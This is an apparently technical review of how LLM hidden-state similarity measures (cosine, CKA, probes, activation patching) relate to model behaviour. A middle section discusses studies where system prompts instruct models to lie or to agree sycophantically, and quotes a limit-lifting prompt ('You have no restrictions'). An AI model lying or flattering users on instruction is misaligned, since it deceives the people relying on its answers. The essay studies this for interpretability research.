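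*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proposed CKA mainly for comparing separately trained networks. The coordinates of two such networks don't correspond, so the cosine between their states would mean little. CKA instead measures how similar the examples are to each other within each network, then compares the two patterns of similarity.

In Usama and Chang's version, the examples are the tokens of one question. The rows of a matrix X hold the tokens' states at one layer without the system prompt, and the rows of Y hold the same tokens' states with it. After subtracting each run's own average state from its rows, they calculate

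CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is the same as making a table of dot products between every two tokens in each run, then taking the cosine between the two tables. It is 1 if the tokens have the same arrangement in both runs, up to rotation and overall size, and 0 if the arrangements have nothing in common.

Suppose a question has four tokens, and a system prompt could change their states in one of three ways.

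| Token | No system prompt | Shifted | Regrouped | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 1) | (10, 11) | (10, 1) | (10, −1) |
| 2 | (10, 1) | (10, 11) | (10, −1) | (10, −1) |
| 3 | (10, −1) | (10, 9) | (10, 1) | (10, 1) |
| 4 | (10, −1) | (10, 9) | (10, −1) | (10, 1) |
| Average cosine with the first run | – | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| CKA with the first run | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The shift adds 10 to the second coordinate of every state. This lowers the cosines, but CKA stays at 1 because subtracting each run's own average removes the shift. The truncation experiment subtracted the same average from both runs, so a shift would have remained visible there. Regrouping hardly affects the cosines because of the shared 10, but token 1 now resembles token 3 instead of token 2, and CKA falls to 0. Reversing the second coordinate leaves CKA at 1 because tokens 1 and 2 still resemble each other.

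Usama and Chang calculated cosine similarity for their runs and found that its correlation with CKA was only 0.03, so we can't infer the paired cosine from their CKA results.

### Which instructions changed the most layers

Usama and Chang counted a layer as changed if its CKA, averaged over the questions, fell below 0.95. To justify this threshold, they measured CKA under identical prompts and got an average of 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. They say the threshold is about 300 standard deviations below that average, but by their figures it is about 16. That gap is still large enough to rule out ordinary noise, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that adding any text at all would have the same effect.

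The table shows the average share of layers that crossed the threshold in the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

| Type of prompt | Example | Layers below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a grumpy old man who hates technology." | 50.3% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% |
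| Minimal | "Respond to the user." | 4.9% |

The gap between persona and safety prompts was also large in the biggest models. In Llama-3.1-70B, the figure was 81.5% of layers for persona prompts and 9.1% for safety prompts. In Qwen2.5-72B, it was 33.0% and 5.1%. Prompt length doesn't explain the gap, since the safety prompts were slightly longer, averaging 15.0 tokens to the persona prompts' 13.8.

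Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions without acting on them deeply. But the safety prompts may have changed the hidden states little because of the questions, which covered general facts, reasoning and creative writing. A safety prompt usually calls for no change in the answers to such questions, whereas a persona or format prompt calls for a change in every answer.

CKA is also unreliable for short questions. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that it tends towards 1, even for unrelated data, when coordinates far outnumber examples. If each token's state in a 20-token question had 4,096 independent random coordinates, two unrelated runs would have a CKA of about 0.995, well above the threshold. Real states vary along far fewer directions, so the bias should be smaller, but it could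 still hide some changes. The bias probably doesn't explain the order of the prompt types, because they all used the same questions.

A single unusual token can have the opposite effect. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, notes that moving one example can bring the CKA of two otherwise identical sets close to 0. This might happen if a full stop becomes a resting position in only one of the two runs.

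### Encoding an instruction without reorganising the states

Usama and Chang trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to test whether the hidden states contained information about the safety prompts. At each layer, the probe predicted the prompt's type from the difference between the states with and without the system prompt. Its accuracy averaged 97.8% and was at least 85% at every layer, compared with 21% for guessing. Information about the prompt was therefore present even in layers where CKA stayed close to 1.

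The probe may have learned to recognise 19 particular wordings instead of five types of instruction, since Usama and Chang don't report testing it on prompts it had not seen. But even a perfect probe would be compatible with a CKA of 1, because the shifted states in the example above differ from the originals by (0, 10) at every token, a difference that a probe could easily detect but that would not lower CKA.

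They interpret this gap between the probe and CKA as encoding without reorganisation, and infer that the model doesn't act deeply on the instruction. That inference is doubtful, because a simple shift can change what a model does. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave models the same texts or images with different questions, such as one about a story's topic and one about its emotion. One shift, identical for all inputs, explained more of the change in the final token's states than any of the more complex transformations they added to it.

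Cheng and Kriegeskorte then applied the shift to the final token's state at a single layer as the model answered the first question. This moved its answers substantially towards those for the second question, although more flexible transformations worked better. They used the same shift for different inputs, whereas Usama and Chang's CKA removes a shift common to the tokens of one question, so the two shifts may differ. Still, a CKA near 1 can't show that an instruction had little effect.

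### Opposite instructions, the same profile

One of the four prompts in the safety group was permissive: "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." Usama and Chang measured the CKA between hidden states with this prompt and with no prompt at every layer, then correlated these values with the layer profile for the three restrictive prompts. The correlation averaged 0.997 across the 14 smaller models and was 0.998 in both Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

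They conclude that the two kinds of instruction use the same computational pathways. However, a profile records only how much the hidden state changed at each layer. As in the earlier example with retrieved passages, a state can move equally far in opposite directions and have the same cosine with the original, so instructions with opposite meanings can produce the same amount of change.

The correlation also doesn't measure how deep a profile's dips are. For example, profiles of 1, 0.99, 0.98 and 1, 0.90, 0.80 have a correlation of exactly 1. Correlating the safety profiles with those of minimal or persona prompts would help, since any added text might affect the same layers. The probe can't show whether the states distinguished the two instructions, because its labels put the permissive prompt in the same class as the restrictive ones.

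Usama and Chang used activation patching to test how the hidden states affect the output, but only on ten programming requests. They replaced the states in the five layers that the system prompt changed most with states from the run without it. In 16 of 17 models, this changed the share of code in the answer more than patching the five least changed layers did. In several model families, however, the sharpest fall in CKA came in the last 6% of the network, where replacing the state largely determines the output anyway.

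They also found that models with more changed layers gave more varied answers across the 20 prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.761. This correlation is across models, so it doesn't show that a model best follows the prompts that cause the most change within it.

### Directions between true and false statements

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, measured both how a model's hidden states changed and whether the model followed the instruction in its system prompt. They gave three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters true and false statements, such as "Antananarivo is a name of a country", and asked whether each statement was true. The control system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." The other system prompts told the model to lie, in 156 different wordings.

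The cosine is between two factuality directions, one for each prompt, rather than between one statement's states under the two prompts. Each direction is the difference between the average state for true statements and the average state for false statements, taken at one token position and layer.

The reversed column of the earlier table shows the difference if we treat its rows as statements, the first two true and the last two false. The factuality direction is (0, 2) without the instruction to lie and (0, −2) with it. The cosine between these directions is −1, although the average cosine between paired states is 0.98 and CKA is 1.

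In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were almost parallel in early layers. They began to separate at around layer 9 of 32 and were nearly opposite in late layers. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms it to follow the instruction.

Some of the late reversal is expected whenever the model complies with an instruction to lie. Near the output, the state that produces the answer must distinguish "True" from "False". A lying model answers "False" to true statements and "True" to false ones, so the direction between true and false statements should flip. The early agreement between the directions and the depth at which they separate are more informative.

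Yang and colleagues summarised the change as the largest drop in cosine from any layer in the first half of the network to any layer in the second half. A drop from parallel vectors (cosine 1) to opposite ones (cosine −1) would be 2. They then shuffled the labels 10,000 times, and the p-value below is the fraction of shuffles that gave a drop at least as large.

| Task | Difference from the control | Average drop | p-value |
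|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | System prompt tells the model to lie | 1.45 | below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | System prompt tells the model to agree, and the user gives a wrong opinion | 1.16 | 0.632 |
| Spatial reasoning | User asks for Bob's point of view instead of Alice's | 1.40 | below 0.0001 |
| Hallucination | Model usually gets these statements wrong | 0.88 | 0.0003 |

The spatial task compares directions between "left" and "right" answers, and it changes the user's question, not the system prompt. Its result suggests that the reversal isn't specific to lying, but is not evidence about the effect of a system prompt.

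Yang and colleagues say that the directions also rotate in the sycophancy task, but shuffling the labels gave at least as large a drop 63% of the time. The test may be too strict, because a shuffle that puts more true statements on one side would reproduce some of the real reversal, though the lying task passed the same test.

Another problem with the sycophancy task is that the user calls every false statement true and every true statement false, while the control contains no opinion. The directions could therefore diverge partly because the model represents the user's opinion, even if it ignores the instruction to agree.

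Hallucination was meant to be the negative control, but its drop in cosine was statistically significant. Yang and colleagues explain that the states in this task don't separate cleanly along one direction, which makes the cosine less meaningful. Before interpreting a large drop, one should therefore check that each condition has a clear direction to compare.

### When the states diverge but the model doesn't comply

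The main lying and sycophancy results include only trials in which the model followed the instruction. In a separate comparison, the drop for lying was 1.45 when the model complied and 1.03 when it didn't. For sycophancy, the figures were 1.16 and 1.00. Divergence therefore tracked compliance to some extent, but the noncompliant groups covered only six system prompts for lying and three for sycophancy.

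A drop of 1.03 is also large in itself, enough to make parallel directions roughly perpendicular. The model did not lie, but someone who saw only this divergence could easily conclude that it had followed the instruction.

Individual trials show more clearly that an instruction can change a model's hidden state without producing the instructed behaviour. Yang and colleagues found one direction that separated honest runs from runs in which the model lied, and another that separated successful lies from failed ones. When a model was instructed to lie but told the truth, its state resembled that of a successful lie along the first direction and that of an honest answer along the second.

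A classifier using these two directions and the factuality direction distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed lies with 90% accuracy, or 77% on system prompts not used in training. Chance accuracy is 33%. The states therefore contain information about whether the model complied, but finding it required examples with known outcomes. A single cosine between whole states would not separate the effect of receiving the instruction from the effect of following it.

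To study how the divergence relates to the answers, Yang and colleagues patched selected attention heads, replacing their outputs in honest runs with their averages from lying runs. A few heads in the middle layers shifted the answers most. As more of these heads were patched, the answers and the factuality direction both moved towards those of the lying runs, while patching the same number of random heads did almost nothing. They conclude that the behaviour and the rotation have a common cause, but do not conclude that the rotation produces the lie.

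### Choosing what to compare with

Leaving out the system prompt measures the combined effect of its content, its length and the presence of any instruction at all. However, the standard template for Qwen2.5 inserts a short default system prompt when the user supplies none, so omitting the prompt can mean replacing it. This might be one reason Usama and Chang found small changes in that family.

A neutral prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant." controls for the presence of an instruction. It should also have the same number of tokens as the prompt under study, for the reasons given in the previous section. Usama and Chang's minimal prompts were a useful comparison, but they were much shorter than most of the other prompts. Yang and colleagues used one fixed control for all their lying prompts, so they didn't match length either.

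Neutral text of the same length is difficult to find. Some of Cheng and Kriegeskorte's comparisons used an irrelevant question, such as "What is the capital of France?", but such a question also gives the model a task. If it served as the control, part of the measured change could come from that task rather than from the instruction under study.

Random words are not a neutral substitute for a prompt, because they can also affect what the hidden states reveal about a text. In *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) placed relevant instructions, irrelevant instructions or random words before texts, then tested how well a classifier could identify the texts' categories from the hidden states. Random words sometimes improved the result, and relevant instructions sometimes made it worse. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which are small and were not trained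 to follow instructions, so newer models may respond differently.

A paraphrase tests whether the change depends on the instruction's meaning or its wording. If two wordings of the same instruction produce states as far apart as two different instructions do, the cosine is mostly measuring wording. The 156 lying prompts provide such a check, and the factuality directions diverged similarly across most of them. Cheng and Kriegeskorte likewise found that transformations fitted to one wording of a question worked largely unchanged for paraphrases.

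Two system prompts can also be similar in wording but not in the behaviour they produce, or the reverse. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to answer in capital letters under the system prompt "You always capitalize your responses." They then counted how often the models answered in capitals under 20 system prompts, including "Write like a royal herald." and "Do not write in uppercase."

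Across prompts, the cosine between the final token's state and the average state in the training examples had a rank correlation with the rate of capitalised answers of 0.90 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.92 in the 14-billion-parameter one. The similarity between the prompts' texts, measured by a separate embedding model, had correlations of −0.24 and −0.19 with that rate. The hidden state was therefore a much better guide to a prompt's effect than its wording was.

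Kwon and colleagues took these correlations from the last or nearly the last layer because they were highest there. The hidden state at that layer largely determines whether the first word will be in capitals, so comparing hidden states is close to comparing the outputs directly. Their comparison also used a reference state known to produce the behaviour, which someone testing an ordinary system prompt may not have.

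A more complete test would compare the original instruction with a paraphrase and with an instruction that uses nearly the same words but means the opposite. If the original is "Use bullet points", the opposite could be "Never use bullet points". The original should produce hidden states closer to those of the paraphrase than to those of the opposite instruction. The test questions also need to have answers that would change if the model followed the instruction, so that the researcher can check whether it complied.

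## Small angles with large effects: ambiguous words and removed layers

In the system-prompt studies, a model's hidden state sometimes changed even though the model did not follow the instruction. Conversely, a small angle between two states does not guarantee similar outputs. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) report that a word's states in two contexts move closer together in late layers while the predictions made from them move further apart.

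Cosine similarity can make this mistake easier. *Latent Undertow* (2026), which measures how typos affect hidden states, compares rotations of 10° and 30°. The larger rotation moves the state three times as far, but the cosines are 0.985 and 0.866, and many readers would read both as "nearly the same".

### One word in two contexts

Scott and colleagues compared sentences that use the same word differently, such as "I need to go to the bank to deposit money" and "The bank of the river was muddy." They did not remove text from a prompt. Some of the words had unrelated meanings, while others had related meanings that had diverged, like "mouse" for the animal and the computer device. They tested GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, and measured each model at the ambiguous word, which was often not the final token of the sentence.

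At each layer, they measured the cosine distance between the word's two states. They also turned each state into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last, a technique called the logit lens, and measured the KL divergence between the two distributions. The table shows results for words with unrelated meanings, with 156 to 167 pairs per model.

| Model | Measure | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
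|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Cosine distance | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| GPT-2 Small | KL divergence | 2.08 | 10.70 | 16.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Cosine distance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | KL divergence, rank | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Cosine distance | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | KL divergence, rank | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

(Some divergences in the larger models were infinite, so Scott and colleagues ranked the values on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranks show where the divergence was largest, but not how large it was.)

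In all three models, the states were furthest apart in the middle layers, but the predictions were furthest apart in the late layers. The pattern was the same for words with related meanings. Scott and colleagues conclude that late layers still encode the distinction between the two meanings, but in a form that cosine similarity captures poorly.

The reconvergence is modest, however. According to the paper's discussion, the separation was smallest where the predictions differed most, but the late distances are at least as high as the early ones in every model, and more than twice as high in GPT-2. Expressed as angles, the distances fall from 63° in the middle layers to 59° in the late ones in Llama, and from 68° to 55° in Qwen. The late angles are still large. For comparison, a single typo in *Latent Undertow* turned the state of the mistyped token by an average of 43° to 56°.

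Scott and colleagues also chose the boundaries between early, middle and late layers after looking at the curves, which makes a peak in the middle group more likely. In Qwen, the distance rose steeply again, to 0.50, at the last layer, which is the only layer whose state produces the model's prediction.

### Context that comes too late

Because tokens can't attend to later ones, the state at "bank" in "The bank of the river was muddy" depends only on "The bank", not on "river". Scott and colleagues say that the state of each ambiguous word already reflects the relevant context, but this can't be true when that context comes after the word.

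In some pairs, the two states can't differ. "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" are identical up to "pen", so the states at "pen" are identical in every layer. Yet in all three models, this pair passed a check that the two contexts led to different next-token predictions (a KL divergence above 0.5). The check must therefore have used predictions from later in the sentence, at least for this pair.

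Even when the words that settle an ambiguous word's meaning come before it, the contexts differ in other ways too. The model should predict a verb after "The grizzly bear" and an object after "She couldn't bear". To rule out some of these differences, Scott and colleagues measured Llama's states for words in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The median distances were 0.113, 0.223 and 0.190 in early, middle and late layers, far below those for ambiguous words.

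This shows that word order alone doesn't explain the separation. But the reordered sentences contain the same words, whereas the sentences with an ambiguous word share few other words. A closer control would be two different sentences that both use "bank" to mean the financial institution.

The control distances also rise and then fall. They drop by 15% from the middle layers to the late ones, compared with 12% for the ambiguous words. The reconvergence therefore probably isn't specific to ambiguous words.

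### How length can inflate the divergence

The KL divergences in GPT-2 are surprisingly high. If one run were certain of the next word, a divergence of 16.45 would mean the other run assigned that word a probability of about one in 14 million. Predictions after a word like "bank" are rarely so extreme.

One possible explanation is that the calculation left out the final normalisation. Scott and colleagues describe multiplying the hidden state by the output matrix and don't mention normalising it first. Without that step, a longer state gives proportionally larger logits and more extreme probabilities. If the logit difference between two candidate words is +1 in one context and −1 in the other, the KL divergence is 0.46. Making both states ten times as long without changing their direction changes the differences to +10 and −10 and raises the divergence to 10.0.

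Hidden states grow longer with depth, so leaving out the normalisation could by itself make the divergence rise from layer to layer while the angle stays the same. It would also explain the infinite values, which Scott and colleagues attribute to predictions that put almost all the probability on one word. If they did leave it out, the rise in KL divergence would be weak evidence that the model separates the meanings more in later layers.

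### Swapping the two states

Scott and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the differences between the states affected the output. They wrote sentence pairs that matched token by token, and kept those whose next-token predictions had a KL divergence above 1 and shared fewer than 40% of their ten most likely tokens. This left 66 to 86 pairs with unrelated meanings per model. At each layer, they copied the state from one sentence into the other, in both directions, and counted how many of the ten most likely tokens then matched the source sentence's.

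| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 34% | 77–79% | 96–97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28–34% | 73–78% | 95–96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23–24% | 66–69% | 95% |

The figures for early swaps are probably close to the pairs' overlap before any swap, since the selection rule kept that overlap below 40%. Early swaps therefore seem to have had little effect.

Scott and colleagues rely most on the late-layer figures as evidence that these states determine the output despite being closer together. But some of this result is guaranteed, because a last-layer swap at the token where the model makes its prediction always succeeds, whether the two states are 5° or 50° apart. If the researchers had patched an earlier token instead, the last-layer swap would have had no effect.

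Swapping the states in the middle layers is a better test, because later layers can still attend to the original sentence and undo the swap. Those layers mostly didn't undo it, so the difference between the states at that depth mattered to the output. However, the swap replaces the whole vector, and the two vectors may also differ in grammar or topic, so the result doesn't show that the word's meaning was responsible.

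It is also unclear which token they patched. Their example is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". The two sentences are identical up to and including "bank", so swapping the states at that word would change nothing. Either most other pairs put the clarifying words before the ambiguous word, or they swapped the states at the end of the sentence.

### Do late angles track predictions?

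In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) find that angles between hidden states become a better guide to predictions in late layers, which looks like the opposite conclusion.

One study ran 1,000 short and 1,000 long Wikipedia extracts, all ending in a full stop, through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. At each layer, it measured the angle between the final-token states of every pair of texts and calculated that angle's rank correlation with the KL divergence between the model's final predictions for the two texts. The correlation rose gradually with depth. Straight-line distance gave a similar result.

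When the test was repeated with the fourth token from the end, which varied from text to text, angles were unrelated to predictions in early layers but became positively correlated with them in roughly the last third of the network. Distances did not become positively correlated with predictions, apparently because the states' lengths varied for reasons unrelated to the prediction. This variation is less of a problem for the two-run comparison, because an ablation normally keeps the final token the same.

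When the words were shuffled, angles at the fourth token from the end did not consistently track predictions. If this is also true of other unusual text, late-layer angles may be less informative for ablations that leave the prompt scrambled.

Haim and McNamee also tested direction and length separately, which a full swap can't do. They gave the models prompts such as "Four months from March is" and moved the final token's state towards the average state for a different answer. Changing only the state's direction shifted the model's preference towards the new answer in late layers, while changing only its length had almost no effect at any layer.

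One suggested explanation is that direction decides which words score highest, while length only makes the prediction more or less confident. This leaves out the final normalisation, which removes most of the effect of length at the last layer. The failure of the length-only change is therefore partly expected and doesn't show that length is unimportant at earlier layers.

### Shrinking distances can still keep their order

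The two findings may be compatible because they concern different quantities. Scott and colleagues compared the average distance at one layer with the average at another. Haim and McNamee asked whether pairs that are further apart within a single layer also have predictions that differ more. Distances can all shrink from one layer to the next while their order becomes a better guide to how much the predictions differ, as in this invented example with three pairs.

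| Pair | KL divergence between final predictions | Distance, middle layer | Distance, late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| B | 2 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| C | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average distance | – | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Rank correlation with KL divergence | – | −0.5 | 1 |

This can happen if late layers add a similar vector to every state. As in the worked calculation with feed-forward outputs, a larger shared component raises all the cosines but needn't change which pairs are furthest apart.

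The published results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it. Scott and colleagues don't report whether the pairs with larger distances at a given layer also had larger divergences, and Haim and McNamee don't report whether their angles shrank on average. The studies also used different models and different kinds of token. Scott and colleagues could settle much of the question with their existing data by calculating the rank correlation between distance and divergence at each layer. Their claim that late distances are only loosely connected to predictions currently rests on averages, which can't show whether pairs with larger distances also have larger divergences.

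In an ablation study, it is safer to compare different ablations at the same layer than to compare one ablation across layers. If removing one passage changes the late-layer state more than removing another does, the prediction may well have changed more too. If removing a passage changes the late-layer state less than the middle-layer state, that is weak evidence that the passage has lost its influence.

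### A layer that barely changes its input

A small difference can also matter because later layers enlarge it. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) studied this while testing a common method for choosing which layers to remove from a model. The method scores each layer as 1 minus the cosine similarity between its input and output. A layer with a low score barely changes the direction of the hidden state, so it seems safe to remove.

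They proved that for any set of distinct inputs with known answers, and any positive score, however small, there is a transformer that gets every answer right and whose lowest-scoring layer has that score. Removing that layer makes every answer wrong.

The proof's simplest case needs only three coordinates and three layers. Suppose the model answers "yes" if the first coordinate of the final state is larger than the second, and "no" otherwise. The correct answer is "yes". The three layers do the following:

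- Layer 1 adds 100 to the third coordinate.
- Layer 2 adds 1 to the first coordinate.
- Layer 3 adds 100 times the first coordinate to itself and subtracts 100 from the third.

| Stage | Full model | Score of the layer | Layer 2 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1, 0) | – | (0, 1, 0) |
| After layer 1 | (0, 1, 100) | 0.99 | (0, 1, 100) |
| After layer 2 | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 | – |
| After layer 3 | (101, 1, 0) | 0.99 | (0, 1, 0) |

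Layer 2 has almost no effect on the angle, but removing it changes the answer from "yes" to "no". This is partly because layer 3 turns the 1 that layer 2 added into 101, which Hinostroza and colleagues call a snowball effect. The large third coordinate also dominates the cosine, although it has no influence on the answer. Similar dominant coordinates have been found in GPT-2.

### How often this happens in real models

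The theorem shows only that such a model can exist. To see whether trained models behave this way, Hinostroza and colleagues removed the 28 middle layers of Pythia, Mistral and OLMo one at a time and measured the change in accuracy on ten datasets. They then correlated this change with the cosine score. A useful score should give a strong negative correlation, because removing a high-scoring layer should lower accuracy more.

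The correlations were −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo, so the score accounted for about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation. Borobia and colleagues found similar figures when they removed parts of two hybrid models.

In the most striking case, layer 16 of OLMo had a low cosine score, but removing it cut accuracy by 66% on average and reduced the model to guessing on one set of science questions. The 66% is probably a share of the accuracy above chance, since Hinostroza and colleagues define a layer's relevance that way. On a four-choice test, where guessing gives 25%, a fall from 55% to 35% would count as a loss of two thirds.

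They also report that the cosine score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This figure overstates the error, because a rank counted as correct only if it exactly matched the layer's position among the 28. By this measure, a random order would be wrong in 96.4% of cases. The score made what they define as a substantial error in 53.6% of cases.

Some of the mismatch comes from the task rather than from amplification. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on mathematics problems but only 1% on programming problems, while the cosine scores were nearly the same for every dataset. No single ranking could have matched both results. For several datasets, the cosine was also averaged over all the tokens in a text, whereas accuracy depended only on the last token.

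Measures based on the output did not always outperform the cosine score. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B, choosing which parts to remove separately for each of eight tests. Average accuracy fell from 70.0% to 59.5% when they chose by cosine score, and to 57.4% when they chose by the divergence between the outputs with and without each part. It fell only to 67.5% when they chose by accuracy on training questions. A change in the output distribution may not affect whether the answer is correct, so it helps to measure the outcome of interest directly.

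The main advantage of the cosine score for removing layers is speed. It took an average of 9 minutes in this experiment, compared with 4.6 hours for the accuracy-based method, which must rerun the model without each layer. Speed is not a reason to ignore the output in a prompt ablation, because both runs already produce one.

### From removed layers to removed text

Hinostroza and colleagues compared a layer's input with its output within one run, and removed part of the network instead of part of the text. The weak correlations are therefore little evidence of how well the difference in hidden states between two prompts predicts the effect of deleting a passage.

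The amplification argument does apply to prompt ablation, because a later layer can enlarge a small difference between hidden states. Suppose that after layer 2 the full prompt gives the state (1, 1, 100) and the ablated prompt gives (0, 1, 100). Their cosine is 0.99995, so the deleted text looks irrelevant at this layer. Layer 3 then produces (101, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which have a cosine of 0.01 and lead to opposite answers. In this example, a researcher who recorded only layer 2 would miss the difference, while recording every layer would reveal it.

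In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) measured how such differences develop in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They made tiny random changes to a token's starting vector and compared the resulting states layer by layer. The difference grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle and shrank in the last layers. The attention and feed-forward blocks enlarged it, while normalisation counteracted this growth. They found the same pattern in a second model with 3.8 billion parameters.

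Random changes have no meanings to distinguish, yet they produce roughly the pattern that Scott and colleagues found for ambiguous words. This is another reason to doubt that the late reconvergence has much to do with word meanings.

Other evidence suggests that some small changes to a model's hidden states have little effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated a token's state in an early layer and measured the effect near the end of the network. In the six models they tested, rotations had little effect until they passed a certain angle. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) similarly describes regions where a small change hardly affects the output, separated by boundaries where it can have a large effect.

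The angle at which the effect became large depended on the direction of the rotation. The most sensitive directions produced up to about 70 times the KL divergence of the least sensitive ones. Directions that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built from a meaningful contrast, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", took effect at smaller angles than mixtures of two such directions. Two ablations that change the early hidden state by the same amount could therefore have very different effects on the answer.

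### When no layers are left

After the last layer, no blocks remain to enlarge a difference, but the output matrix can still give a small one a large effect. The matrix stretches some directions of the final state more than others. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, finds that the least stretched directions matter more than average.

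Xu explains this with the example "She poured the milk into the", after which "cup" and "glass" may be almost equally likely. A small change in the difference between their logits can reverse the prediction, while the same change between two implausible words has almost no effect. The total movement of the logits does not distinguish the two cases, because it counts every word in the vocabulary equally.

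To test this, Xu took the final states of ten models with up to 8 billion parameters and replaced the part of each state in the 5% least stretched directions with its average over other texts. As a control, Xu made random changes of the same length. The replacements moved the logits less than the random changes did, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much. These directions carry a large share of the difference between the two most likely words.

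Depending on the model, the replacement changed the prediction more than the random changes did in only 47% to 68% of texts, and a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss. An average over many prompts can therefore hide the few in which a small movement of the final state determines the next word.
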